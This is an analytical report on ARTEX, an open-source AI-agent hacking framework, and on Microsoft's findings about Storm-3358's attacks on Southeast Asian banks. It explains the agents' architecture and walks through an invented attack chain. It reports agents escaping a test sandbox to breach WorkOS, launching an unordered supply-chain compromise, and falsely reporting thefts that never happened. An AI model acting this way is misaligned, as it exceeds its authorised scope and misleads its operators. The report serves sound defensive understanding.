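# Storm-3358's use of the AI hacking tool ARTEX against Southeast Asian banks

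## What is ARTEX and how does it carry out an attack?

On 6 November 2026, Microsoft reported that Storm-3358, a financially motivated group based in Cambodia, had been using the AI hacking tool ARTEX since October against financial institutions, mainly in Southeast Asia. ARTEX is a free, open-source framework in which AI agents carry out a penetration test with little human direction. It can do almost all of the work, from searching for weak points to collecting data, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, a Vietnamese article about Microsoft's report.

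A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. For example, a bank might hire a security firm and sign a document listing which systems the testers may attack. The testers then do roughly what a criminal would do. They look for machines that can be reached from the internet and for weaknesses in them (reconnaissance). They break into one if they can, then try to reach others in the same network from there (lateral movement). Afterwards, the bank gets a report and fixes what the testers found. Only the owner's consent separates this from a crime, and software cannot reliably check for consent, so a tool that works well for testers tends to work well for criminals too.

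Much of the work is dull, with testers listing servers, trying one thing after another and noting what failed. It is an obvious candidate for automation, but a large language model can't do it alone. A model reads and writes text and code, so it can suggest what to try next when shown a server's response, but it can't try it. Kovalenko's thesis at Aalto University in Finland lists further obstacles: a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, keeps no lasting memory between sessions, and writes inconsistent commands. A long test produces a great deal of text, and a model with no record of a dead end may well propose it again.

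An agent is a model that has a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own next steps. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents and How They Are Used in Pentesting* (2026) describes an agent that starts a scan of a web application's address without a person telling it to. The framework is the software around the models. It assigns the tasks, runs the tools and stores the results, which provides the memory that a model lacks on its own.

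ARTEX is a framework and has no model of its own. Matthias Yeo, chief executive of CyberXCenter, says in The Straits Times' *AI tool Artex hijacked for hacking globally, drawing FBI warning* that ARTEX can become more capable as the models behind it improve. An operator may be able to carry out stronger attacks with the same code by switching to a stronger model.

### Where ARTEX came from

A developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in July 2026 (on 26 July, according to Kiến Thức). The Straits Times identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Li said the tool was meant to help organisations test their own security through simulated attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice to organisations dated 13 November, also records the developer's statement that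 ARTEX was for authorised testing within defined limits. Within ten weeks, between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project. Li withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of criminal use, but other people already had copies.

TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* dates ARTEX's emergence to the summer of 2025, a year earlier than the other sources. This is almost certainly a slip. The FBI and Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) both give July 2026, and another TechRadar article, *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, gives late July 2026. Counts of consoles, the web pages from which operators control their copies, also support the 2026 date. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*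 (2026), which uses internet scan data from 1 June 2026 onwards, reports fewer than ten new ARTEX consoles a week in August. A popular tool that had been public for a year would probably have left more traces.

ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, also wrote ScopeSentry, a Chinese program that finds an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for vulnerabilities. According to TechRadar, Censys, a company that maps the internet, considers ScopeSentry widely used and describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of it. ARTEX can import ScopeSentry's findings for its agents to use, including domain names, network addresses and open ports (the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections).

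An early forerunner of ARTEX was PentestGPT, which in 2023 could read scan results and suggest the next step, though a person still typed every command, according to the website AppSec Santa. Over the next two years, agents began running commands themselves. HexStrike AI and Villager, both from 2025, connected models to existing penetration testing tools much as ARTEX does. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys found HexStrike AI on the same servers as ARTEX, so some operators may keep more than one such framework available.

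### From a goal to a report

An operator first installs ARTEX on a server they control, not on the victim's machines. As The Hacker News points out, investigators will therefore find no ARTEX program on a machine that its agents have attacked. They have to work from the incoming traffic and whatever the agents changed or left behind.

The operator then connects one or more outside models. Microsoft says ARTEX "can use any AI model", according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among those it works with. The choice of model is probably the most important one the operator makes. It affects how capable the agents are, what a run costs and what the agents will refuse to do, because guardrails, the training and filters that make a model turn down harmful requests,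 come with the model.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), which Infosecurity Magazine summarises, outlines what happens next. The operator defines the target and the scope (the systems that the agents may attack) and states a goal in ordinary language. A goals model splits the job into objectives that the system can verify. "Obtain a list of user accounts from this server" is a better objective than "Test the company's security" because the system can check whether the agents have obtained the list, but no result would show that they have finished testing the company's security.

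Planner agents choose the steps towards each objective, and worker agents carry them out using ordinary security tools. ARTEX comes with tools for reconnaissance, mapping the pages and functions of a web application, attacking through a web browser, and placing a web shell, which is a small program on a web server that accepts remote commands. Operators can add other tools, such as ones for guessing or stealing passwords, so a particular copy may be able to do more than the built-in tools allow.

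*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* goes further into how the agents share what they learn. It seems to take the description from an unnamed technology commentator, which makes it weaker evidence than Microsoft's outline, though the two fit together well. On this account ARTEX keeps two linked records in a database:

- The asset graph holds what the agents know about the target: its domains, servers and services.
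- The exploration graph holds the attack itself, with each goal, each step and each weakness found, tied to the system it concerns.

The planner reads the exploration graph and draws up an ordered to-do list. It releases a task only when the steps before it have succeeded. A worker performs the task and updates both graphs, which prompts the planner to check the exploration graph again. The cycle repeats until the agents meet the objective. If a task fails, the planner can use that information to choose differently on the next pass. The records also partly address Kovalenko's complaint about memory, because the database stores the whole operation and no single model has to keep track of it.

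At the end, a reporter agent writes up the attack for the operator, with the steps to reproduce it and a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the weakness is real. A tester gives this report to the client, whose engineers need to repeat the attack before they can fix the cause, but a criminal can use it to break in again.

A person can step in at almost any point. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes a dashboard from which the operator can watch the agents, review their findings, follow the network traffic and intervene. But in the cases that Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) covers, operators could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little further involvement.

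An operator can write scope rules about which systems are off limits. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, noted that ARTEX does not technically enforce these rules, as Shivam reports. Whether the agents stay within the scope depends on the configuration and the model. A criminal uses the scope only as a list of targets, but the lack of enforcement should worry an honest tester, whose contract may cover one company and not the supplier whose servers it shares.

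### One objective, followed through

Suppose an invented lender, Harbour Savings, hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could read its customers' loan applications. The lender puts one fake application in its database for the test. The tester lists Harbour Savings' systems as the scope and types in the goal, which is to read the fake application without starting from a valid login.

The goals model turns this into three objectives. The agents must first list the lender's systems that respond from the internet, then get into one of them without a login, and finally return the text of the fake application. The last objective is simple to check because the tester knows the text and the agents have no honest way to produce it except by reaching the record.

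A worker runs the reconnaissance tools and finds the main banking site, a portal where outside brokers submit loan papers, and an old server that shows only a holding page. All three go into the asset graph. The planner puts the banking site first because customer data is probably behind it, and assigns a worker to look for a way around the login page. The worker checks the page for several common programming mistakes and finds none. The site eventually starts blocking the requests, and the worker records the attempt in the exploration graph as a failure, along with the reason.

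That entry reactivates the planner. It could send a worker to try the same page from a different network address, and Microsoft has seen ARTEX users vary their addresses to get past simple blocks. Here it moves from the login page to the broker portal, which has fewer users and may have been maintained less carefully. A worker maps the portal's pages and finds one that accepts documents without a login. This is an unauthenticated file upload, the kind of flaw that Storm-3358 exploited in the campaign Microsoft reported. The worker uses it to run a small program on the portal's server, which meets the second objective.

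The planner then adds a task to find out what else this server can reach, which nobody had listed at the start. The portal keeps the password for the loans database in a settings file. A worker uses it to log in to the database, finds the fake application and copies the text, which matches. The reporter agent writes up the route, including the upload page and the stored password. Harbour Savings then closes the page and replaces the password.

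The detour through the broker portal is realistic. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding and exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, such as partner and supplier portals, employee applications and old services. It probably helps that an agent can try less promising servers for the price of some more model use, while a human tester with only a week may never get to them.

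### How this differs from a scanner

The agents can be compared with the automatic security scanners that companies have had for many years. A conventional scanner runs fixed checks. It sends each machine a series of requests, compares the responses with a catalogue of known flaws and lists any matches. At Harbour Savings, it might have found some out-of-date software on the old server. It might also have found the open upload page, but only if somebody had already written a check for it. If the lender's own staff had built the portal, there may well have been no such check.

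A typical scanner might have listed the upload page, but it would have stopped there. A person would then have had to notice that the page gave access to a server, search the server, and recognise the password. ARTEX's agents connect these steps themselves. Shivam likewise contrasts tools that follow predefined scans with a framework that chooses its next step from earlier results. This ability matters most when no single flaw is serious, because a weak password or a missing login check may rank low on a scanner's list but still form part of a route to the database.

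Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security, says ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques" and relies on common tools that testers already had. A competent human attacker could have done everything the agents did at Harbour Savings, but would have taken longer and could not have worked on fifty other lenders at the same time.

A scanner still has some advantages. It is cheap to run, and two runs against an unchanged system should give much the same list. Two ARTEX runs may take different routes because the models do not always make the same choice from the same information, so one run may find the broker portal's flaw and the other may miss it. The agents also make a kind of mistake that a fixed check does not. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), citing Check Point's research, reports that in one cryptocurrency campaign they sometimes mistook a successful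 server response for a successful theft, and the attacker earned nothing.

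## What did Microsoft report about Storm-3358?

The main source on Storm-3358 is Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), published on its security blog on 6 November. Microsoft's one-sentence summary of the post gives only the group's motive, tool, target sector and starting month. Three news accounts add detail. Jones's *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (2026) covered the post for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, and CafeF's *AI hack miễn phí đang nhắm vào các ngân hàng* and the Kiến Thức article summarised it in Vietnamese. Microsoft edited the post on 10 November, after CafeF and Jones had published, so their articles would lack anything added or corrected in that edit.

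All three accounts rely on Microsoft, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Everything public about the group seems to come from Microsoft, which also sells security software. According to CafeF, Microsoft concluded that defenders need their own AI to investigate attacks in large networks, and Microsoft sells such AI too. There is no particular reason to think Microsoft exaggerated the campaign, but separate evidence from a second security company would make the account much stronger.

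### Who the group targeted

Storm-3358 mainly targeted Southeast Asia, but it also targeted a small number of large financial institutions elsewhere, according to CafeF. Jones describes attacks on "banking and other industry firms in Southeast Asia and across the globe". Microsoft's title and summary both limit the campaign to the financial sector, so Jones's description is probably too broad. "Financial institutions" can include insurers, brokers and payment companies as well as banks, and none of the accounts breaks down the targets by type.

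Somebody probably chose these targets. An indiscriminate scan of the world's financial companies would have found many small, badly maintained ones outside Southeast Asia, but the group's few targets outside the region were large.

Microsoft says the campaign began in October but does not give an exact date. ARTEX's developer, Li Puhua, withdrew the code on October 8, so the group may have downloaded the original before then or obtained someone else's copy afterwards.

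### How the group got in

The group began by scanning systems reachable from the internet. CafeF says the group used ARTEX together with ordinary automated tools. According to CafeF, the signs of AI scanning that Microsoft describes include heavy use of Nmap, which lists a machine's open ports, and curl, which sends requests to web addresses. Network administrators use both programs every day, so finding either in a bank's logs would mean little unless the volume was unusual.

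The group used the scan to look for a way in. Jones says it then exploited two flaws: server-side request forgery and anonymous (unauthenticated) file upload.

Server-side request forgery lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Suppose the broker portal at Harbour Savings, the invented lender, allows brokers to paste in a link to a property valuation, which the portal's server then fetches. An outsider pastes in the address of an internal system instead. The firewall would block a direct request from the outsider, but it lets the portal's server through. If the internal system trusts any request from inside the network, it responds, and the portal may pass the response back to the outsider.

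Banks work hard to separate their public websites from the systems that hold customers' accounts, and this flaw can let an attacker get from one to the other. It can be worse when the server runs in the cloud, because cloud servers can often request temporary passwords from an internal address. In 2019, an attacker used a flaw of this kind to obtain cloud credentials from the US bank Capital One, and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States. But the flaw doesn't usually let an attacker run programs on the server, and some versions never show the attacker a response. The damage depends mostly on what the server can reach.

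The way into Harbour Savings' broker portal was a file upload that required no login. Real banks often have good reasons to allow such uploads. Someone opening an account, for example, may need to send a photo of an identity card before they have a login. This is reasonably safe if the server checks the file's type and stores it where it will never be run as a program. If the server might run the file, an attacker can upload a small program instead of a photo and take control of the web application, and perhaps the whole machine. The server may also hold earlier applicants' identity cards and salary slips, which the attacker could sell without going any further into the bank.

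Jones doesn't say whether the group used both flaws against the same institution. The flaws would work well together, because a forged request might reach an internal upload page that outsiders can't open, but the group could just as easily have used them against different companies. None of the three news accounts names a vulnerable product. If the flaws were in commercial software, every bank that uses it would want to know, but the banks' own staff may have written the vulnerable pages, in which case there would be no product to name and each bank would have to check its own code.

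### What the group did once inside

After exploiting the flaws, the group installed remote access tools, which let someone control a computer from a distance. Jones calls them remote-access Trojans, the usual term when an attacker installs such software by deception or force. CafeF says they were open source.

An attacker who can already run programs on a server still has reasons to install an open-source remote access tool. If the bank notices the upload page and closes it, the tool keeps working until somebody finds and removes it. These tools often connect outwards from the bank to the attacker, and many firewalls restrict outgoing connections less than incoming ones. The tools are also free, and because anyone can download them, investigators learn little about who installed them, much less than they would from a program that only one group had ever used.

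The last step in the news accounts is lateral movement, which they describe only as an aim. CafeF says the group installed the software to stay in the network and move through it, and Kiến Thức describes a similar aim. Neither reports that the group reached a second machine, and Jones's description of the intrusion stops at the installation. Access to a web server is often not enough to steal a bank's money, because payment systems usually sit on a separate part of the network and a large transfer may need the approval of two employees.

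### Which steps involved ARTEX

The coverage clearly links ARTEX to Storm-3358's scanning, but the link gets weaker with each later step of the attack. Readers could easily conclude that ARTEX carried out the whole attack, because the articles describe the tool's general capabilities before they discuss Storm-3358.

| Step | What the accounts report | Link to ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Mainly Southeast Asian financial institutions | None reported; normally the operator's job |
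| Scanning | ARTEX alongside ordinary automated tools | Clear |
| Breaking in | Server-side request forgery and unauthenticated file upload | Likely, but the accounts don't separate ARTEX from the other tools |
| Keeping access | Open-source remote access tools | None reported |
| Lateral movement | An aim of installing those tools | None reported |

CafeF describes the scanning and the break-in in a single sentence that links ARTEX and the ordinary tools to both. Jones writes that the attacks combined ARTEX with conventional tools and that "the hackers" exploited the flaws, but "the hackers" could mean people, AI agents or both.

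Microsoft may later have summarised Storm-3358's use of ARTEX as scanning for systems to exploit. On 25 November, as Help Net Security quotes it, the company said that the campaigns it had recently reported used ARTEX to search public repositories for secrets, to enable a supply chain compromise, and to "scan internet-facing systems for exploitation". These uses seem to match Microsoft's earlier posts. According to CafeF, Microsoft wrote on 5 November about ARTEX users searching GitHub for keys that developers had published by mistake. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, covers the second use. The scanning would then refer to Storm-3358.

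A person may well have taken over after that, since remote access tools are designed for people to use. But ARTEX's agents could also have continued, using the built-in web shell tool or others that the operator had added. The lack of a reported link is therefore only weak evidence that ARTEX played no part in the later steps.

ARTEX's worker agents run conventional tools, so the distinction between ARTEX and "conventional tools" is blurry. A bank's log of an Nmap scan might look much the same whether an agent or a person started it. The pace and variety of the requests would help to tell them apart. CafeF says this campaign differed mainly in its speed, because the AI keeps trying variations and moves to the next step within seconds.

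None of the accounts gives the total length of a Storm-3358 intrusion. Coverage of Microsoft's ARTEX research includes two short attack times, but both are from other cases. Help Net Security reports that Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In a separate case, it took five minutes to go from searching GitHub to taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's online store for passwords and keys.

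### How many banks did it break into?

Microsoft's summary uses the word "targeting", which is a much weaker claim than saying the group broke in. A bank is a target when someone scans its website for a way in, which happens to large banks all the time. It is compromised only when the attacker gains some control over one of its systems or accesses data that should be off limits.

Storm-3358 probably compromised at least one institution. Jones reports that the group installed remote access tools on a server, which it could not have done without first getting into the server. The number of institutions compromised is unknown, and Storm-0940's record suggests that the number targeted is a poor guide to it. That group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, and most of the attacks failed, according to CafeF. In one run of password guessing against eight organisations, it made more than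 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, and Microsoft recorded no successful ones.

CafeF and Kiến Thức both point out that Microsoft left a lot unsaid. Between their lists and the silence of all three news accounts on other points, the main gaps are:

- **Victims.** Microsoft gave neither names nor a number.
- **Countries.** It named no country where the group attacked an institution. "Southeast Asia" covers Singapore, with some of the region's largest banks, as well as much poorer countries whose banks may spend far less on security.
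- **Successful break-ins.** Without a number, nobody outside Microsoft can work out a success rate.
- **Losses.** No account gives a sum, or mentions a ransom demand, a fraudulent transfer or a sale of stolen data. The group wants money, but how it meant to get it is unclear. Microsoft did file the post under "Credential theft", so stolen passwords may have been part of the plan.
- **Models.** None of the accounts says which model Storm-3358 connected to ARTEX.

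The FBI's notice of 13 November gives a clue to which AI model Storm-3358 used with ARTEX. Its analysis of ARTEX copies under attackers' control found that DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. One of those is the best guess for Storm-3358 too, though it is based on what other attackers do. Identifying the model would be useful because a company that runs it for customers may have records of what the group asked it to do, and could close the group's account.

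Microsoft may have left out the banks' names because the victims could be its customers, who would not want to be named. It may have left out the countries because, where there are only a few big banks, naming the country might almost identify the bank. A total number of break-ins for the whole region would carry less of that risk, so its omission is harder to explain, but Microsoft may not know the number. It can see what its own products and cloud services record, and could miss a theft of data from a bank that uses another company's security software.

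### What authorities in the region have said

No central bank, financial regulator or cybersecurity agency in Southeast Asia appears in any of this coverage as confirming an attack by Storm-3358.

The Straits Times reported in November that Singapore had no confirmed ARTEX victims, which is the nearest thing to a statement about victims. Its source was Matthias Yeo of CyberXCenter, a security executive who was not speaking for the government. He might not hear about a break-in that a bank had reported only to its regulator, and a bank that had not yet detected the attackers in its network would have nothing to report. His statement would also be true if Storm-3358 had scanned every bank in Singapore and failed to get in.

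In the same article, The Straits Times lists who has been behind ARTEX attacks. The list includes Storm-0940, a China-based group that attacked foreign ministries, and the unidentified attackers who hit South Korean financial institutions and Japanese companies. It omits Storm-3358, although the article came out at least a week after Microsoft's post and the paper is based in the region the group mainly targeted. This may be an oversight, or a local reporter may have had little to follow up without a named victim or country.

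On 4 November, two days before Microsoft's post, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned financial companies about a group it calls Crafty Falcon. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CERT-In said the group had been attacking financial and cryptocurrency organisations with several AI tools, including ARTEX. Security organisations often have different names for the same hackers, so Crafty Falcon and Storm-3358 might overlap. Both used ARTEX and targeted financial companies, but many attackers had ARTEX by November, and no source connects the two groups.

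The FBI's notice doesn't clarify this point either. It lists financial services among many affected industries, but the cases Infosecurity Magazine highlights from it, the South Korean attacks and the supply chain compromise, don't involve Southeast Asian banks.

The campaign may still have done harm that never became public, because banks dislike publicity about break-ins and many report them to regulators in confidence. But a theft large enough to shut down a bank's services or affect many customers would have been hard to keep quiet for a month.

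### What a "Storm" number means

The name "Storm-3358" gives some indication of how far Microsoft has got with attribution, the judgement of who is behind an attack. Microsoft names hacking groups after weather. If it ties a group to a government, the weather word stands for the country, such as Typhoon for China and Sleet for North Korea. For other groups, the word stands for a motive, such as Tempest for financial gain.

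"Storm-3358" is a temporary name. According to the 2024 version of its naming guide, Microsoft uses "Storm" and a four-digit number for activity that is newly discovered, unknown or still developing. Once Microsoft has high confidence about the origin or identity of whoever is responsible, it either gives the group a permanent name or merges it into one it already tracks. Storm-3358 could therefore be part of a group that Microsoft already knows under another name.

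The guide also describes a Storm as a cluster of activity, which is a little different from a gang with a fixed membership. Investigators infer that the same people were behind attacks that share servers, tools or habits. They can be wrong, since two criminal groups that rented the same servers might look like one. This mistake may be more likely when many attackers use the same free tools.

A Storm number doesn't indicate whether a government is involved. The title of Microsoft's post about Storm-0940 includes the words "nation-state campaign". In Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026), Storm-2990 is a criminal network of people who operate phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for stealing logins through fake pages, and Storm-3119 is an illegal marketplace that sells phishing tools.

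### How strong is the evidence for Cambodia?

Jones and CafeF state that Storm-3358 is based in Cambodia, while Kiến Thức says only that people believe it operates there. None of them reports what evidence Microsoft has for this location or how confident Microsoft is in it. By contrast, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company CrowdStrike said it had moderate confidence that the attacker in the South Korean campaign was a Chinese speaker with a financial motive.

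Storm-3358's Cambodian base is slightly at odds with its Storm label, which Microsoft keeps until it has high confidence about a group's origin or identity. Microsoft may know roughly where these people work but not who they are. Or it may be only fairly confident about Cambodia, and news coverage may have left out that qualification.

Investigators usually locate a group by combining clues such as payment records, members' working hours, the language settings on their machines, and occasional slips in which someone connects without hiding their address. Any of these can mislead, and server location is probably the least reliable clue. By 4 November, Censys had counted 1,465 servers with an ARTEX console open to the internet, including 726 in the United States, 387 in Hong Kong and 177 in China, according to CafeF. These figures don't show where ARTEX's operators are, because people rent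 servers wherever it is cheap and convenient. Whether a group has servers in Cambodia is therefore weak evidence of whether it is based there.

Even if Microsoft is right about where Storm-3358 is based, its members could be from elsewhere. Cambodia has a large online-fraud industry, much of which operates from guarded compounds. Its bosses and workers come from many countries, and some of the workers are held in the compounds by force. None of the accounts of Microsoft's report links Storm-3358 to this industry. The compounds mostly make their money by persuading people to send it to them through fake romances and investments, which takes very different skills from breaking into a bank's servers. A tool like ARTEX might make it easier for a fraud gang to start hacking banks, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

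A base in Cambodia also doesn't imply that the Cambodian government is involved, and none of the accounts suggests that it is. A government may be unaware of a group on its territory, tolerate it, or employ it, and the location alone doesn't show which is true.

The financial motive is somewhat better evidence against state backing, but it isn't conclusive, because North Korean government hackers also steal to raise money for the state. US prosecutors blame them for the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. But Microsoft seems to treat the two categories as separate. Its post of 25 November, as quoted by Help Net Security, refers to "both state-sponsored and financially motivated threat actors", and Microsoft had described Storm-3358 as financially motivated on 6 November.

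### Is Storm-3358 Chinese?

Infosecurity Magazine's article on the 25 November post lists Storm-3358 as one of four "Chinese-nexus actors", along with Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon and Storm-0940. "Nexus" is a loose term that can mean a link to a government, a location or just a language. Most readers would still take the list to mean that Storm-3358 is somehow connected to the Chinese state, especially because the article introduces the groups in Microsoft's post as Chinese and North Korean state groups.

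Microsoft's sentence, as Help Net Security quotes it, doesn't support this, because it lists six groups together without linking any of them to a country. Microsoft's own summary of the post does the same. Under Microsoft's naming system, the two Typhoon groups are Chinese, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Microsoft had tied Storm-0940 to China in October. The sixth group is Storm-3358, which Microsoft had described as financially motivated and, according to Jones and CafeF, as based in Cambodia.

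The label is probably a sorting mistake. Infosecurity Magazine divided the six names into a Chinese group and a North Korean group, with no group for criminals, so Storm-3358 had to be put in one of the two. TechRadar, covering the same post, describes only Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon as state-sponsored and names Storm-3358 separately. But it also names Storm-0940 separately, which weakens this evidence.

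Some or all of Storm-3358's members may be Chinese or speak Chinese, but their use of ARTEX is poor evidence of this. Although a Chinese engineer wrote the tool, translated copies are in circulation, as TechRadar notes, and North Korean groups also use it. In October, Microsoft called the criminal network around Storm-2990 "Chinese-language", so it does publish such details when it has them and thinks they are relevant. No account of its 6 November post reports a similar description of Storm-3358.

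## How much can ARTEX do without a person, and how well?

The best evidence comes from ten ARTEX consoles that attackers had left unsecured, with databases anyone on the internet could read. The security company Check Point's research arm, Check Point Research, found them and published its findings on 5 November. It could see what each operator had asked for, which models they had connected and what the agents did next. A victim's logs rarely show which decisions were the person's and which were the agents'.

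Ten is a small sample, given that more than 1,600 consoles were reachable from the internet at the time, and it isn't random. An operator who leaves a database open may be careless in other ways, so better-run campaigns might look different. The targets were also mostly easier to attack than a bank. IT-Online lists cryptocurrency services, gambling sites, payment companies and grey-market services for iPhone apps.

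### Three campaigns from the operators' databases

IT-Online and *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), a Polish-language Spider's Web article about the study, give enough detail to compare three campaigns.

| What the operator wanted | Targets | Time | What the agents took | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 unofficial app-signing services | 14 to 29 October | More than 300, with passwords | 3 |
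| Game logins | 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games | About 5 days | More than 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 at first, mostly connected with payments | 4 days | Database access and cloud credentials, but no money | $0 |

The operator ran two consoles in parallel and mostly asked about progress and which target was closest to being breached. Shivam reports that the agents got in through administrator passwords that developers had written into the software, interfaces that required no login, and flaws that let an outsider run programs on the server. The agents then searched the servers for signing certificates. Stolen ones have resale value because they let the holder distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's App Store. The agents tested whether each certificate's password worked, whether the private key was there,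 and whether the certificate had expired or Apple had revoked it.

Getting the game logins took less ingenuity. Some of the sites kept sensitive data in files that anyone could download with a web browser if they knew where to look, and one 21.5-megabyte file contained information for taking over accounts. The agents worked out where to look, with only an initial instruction from the operator.

In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings from 292 objectives. That is about 1,370 messages per objective, and roughly 70 a minute for four days. The message count is a poor measure of harm, because an agent may need many messages to investigate a single page and give up on it. But no human team could have kept up that pace, and Check Point says the operator gave no further prompts after setting the goals.

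The operator was more involved than the phrase "no further prompts" suggests. Somebody had to supply the 292 targets. According to Spider's Web, the operator also let the agents look for more victims after the first attempts failed to bring in any money. Both accounts could be true if the agents worked through each objective alone while a person occasionally changed the campaign's direction.

### The thefts that never happened

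In several cases, the agents told the operator that they had withdrawn cryptocurrency, but the operator's wallet had a balance of zero and no transactions. The agents had asked a server to make a payment, received a reply marked "success", and taken this to mean that the money had moved.

A reply of this kind often means only that the server has received a correctly formatted request. Suppose the agents got into Harbour Savings, the invented lender, and submitted a transfer of $50,000. The server might reply "success" and put the transfer in a queue for a second employee to approve. The agents would record a theft and move on to the next target, even if the employee later rejected the transfer.

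ARTEX's verifiable objectives should prevent this, but the agents can verify the wrong thing. Here they checked the server's reply instead of the wallet. The certificate campaign went better because the agents' tests closely matched what the operator wanted, and the agents correctly rejected about 99% of what they had stolen. ARTEX's reports may therefore be fairly reliable for things an agent can test directly, such as a password, but much less reliable for events that happen elsewhere, such as a payment.

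The 230 findings may also be unreliable, since each is an agent's own report of a weakness. But some of the break-ins were real. Check Point reports that the agents exploited flaws that let them run programs on servers, got into databases, and obtained cloud credentials.

One agent carried out a supply chain compromise that nobody had told it to attempt. While investigating the systems behind a cryptocurrency wallet, it found an interface that needed no login and exposed the keys to a cloud storage account. The account held the iPhone apps and web pages that a cryptocurrency service offered to its customers, and the keys allowed the agent to change them. The agent worked out that it could attack the customers through these files, altered one, and confirmed that the change had taken effect. The owners later restored the original file, according to Spider's Web, and Check Point found no evidence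 that the operator made any money from the compromise.

### How much the attacks cost

The certificate campaign used about 36 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies bill by. Check Point estimated the bill at $700 to $1,500, based on DeepSeek's official prices. The campaign produced three usable certificates, so each cost the operator about $230 to $500, plus server rent. Whether that meant a loss or a decent profit depends on what a certificate sells for.

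The cryptocurrency campaign used 167.5 million tokens, which would have cost less than $10 at the same average price. The token count seems too low, because it comes to about 420 tokens per message and agents usually send a model far more text than that each time. It may leave out some of that text. Even if the real total was a hundred times higher, the operator would have spent only a few hundred dollars. An attacker can afford to run many such campaigns that earn nothing if one eventually pays.

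### A break-in that nobody ordered

The clearest case of ARTEX working without a person was an accident. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that an agent got out of its isolated test environment while a security researcher was using ARTEX to run benchmark tests. The agent broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers, and obtained customer data. WorkOS confirmed the breach on 6 November and said it was unintended. The researcher deleted the data.

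The WorkOS breach shows that an agent can choose a real target, get in and take data when no person wants it to do any of this. WorkOS admitted that its own security failings had led to the breach and that it had been slow to notice the agent's requests, so the case doesn't show that ARTEX can get into a well-defended company.

More capable attackers may still intervene in what the agents do. CrowdStrike says a person steered the agents at key decision points when VAPOR PANDA, a group it links to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It would make sense for a person to intervene more when the choice of victim matters more. A group like VAPOR PANDA may care which ministry it gets into and what it takes, whereas the operators Check Point described would have accepted almost any victim with something to steal.

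### What Amazon's decoys captured

Amazon also obtained attackers' records through MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy systems. From 3 October to 5 November, these decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' operating memory, according to CJ Moses on Amazon's security blog. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the decoys looked like popular services for accessing large language models.

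To steal keys to such services, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to run the models for the next round of theft. The agents probably mistook a decoy for a working service and sent their own work through it. The framework has to send a model its history with each request, so in this case that history would have gone to Amazon.

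The records contained instructions as well as results. In one campaign, the operators had planned the job in some detail before handing it to the agents. They told the agents to go through a fixed sequence of countries, prioritize companies' live sites over personal projects, and grade each stolen key by whether it worked and what it could reach. Sample instructions also put targets in mainland China and government domains off limits. A separate campaign used live deepfakes, or AI-generated video, to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

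Moses states without qualification that the attackers used ARTEX. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* says Amazon had moderate confidence in this, but it has probably attached the phrase to the wrong claim. Cybernews applies "moderate confidence" to Amazon's view that the attackers were various groups linked to China. The evidence for that link included prompts in simplified Chinese and computers set to Chinese time.

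Amazon could not verify every result in the records. The records name hundreds of targets, and Cybernews warns that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. The false cash-outs that Check Point found make this warning more serious, because Amazon was reading the agents' own notes, which could contain similar mistakes. The stolen keys are more believable than most of the other claims, because the attackers could not pay for anything with a key that didn't work.

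### How fast the agents work

In the fastest published ARTEX attack, a case from Microsoft, the agent went from a GitHub search to taking data from Azure Key Vault in five minutes. It got in with a valid key that a developer had published by mistake.

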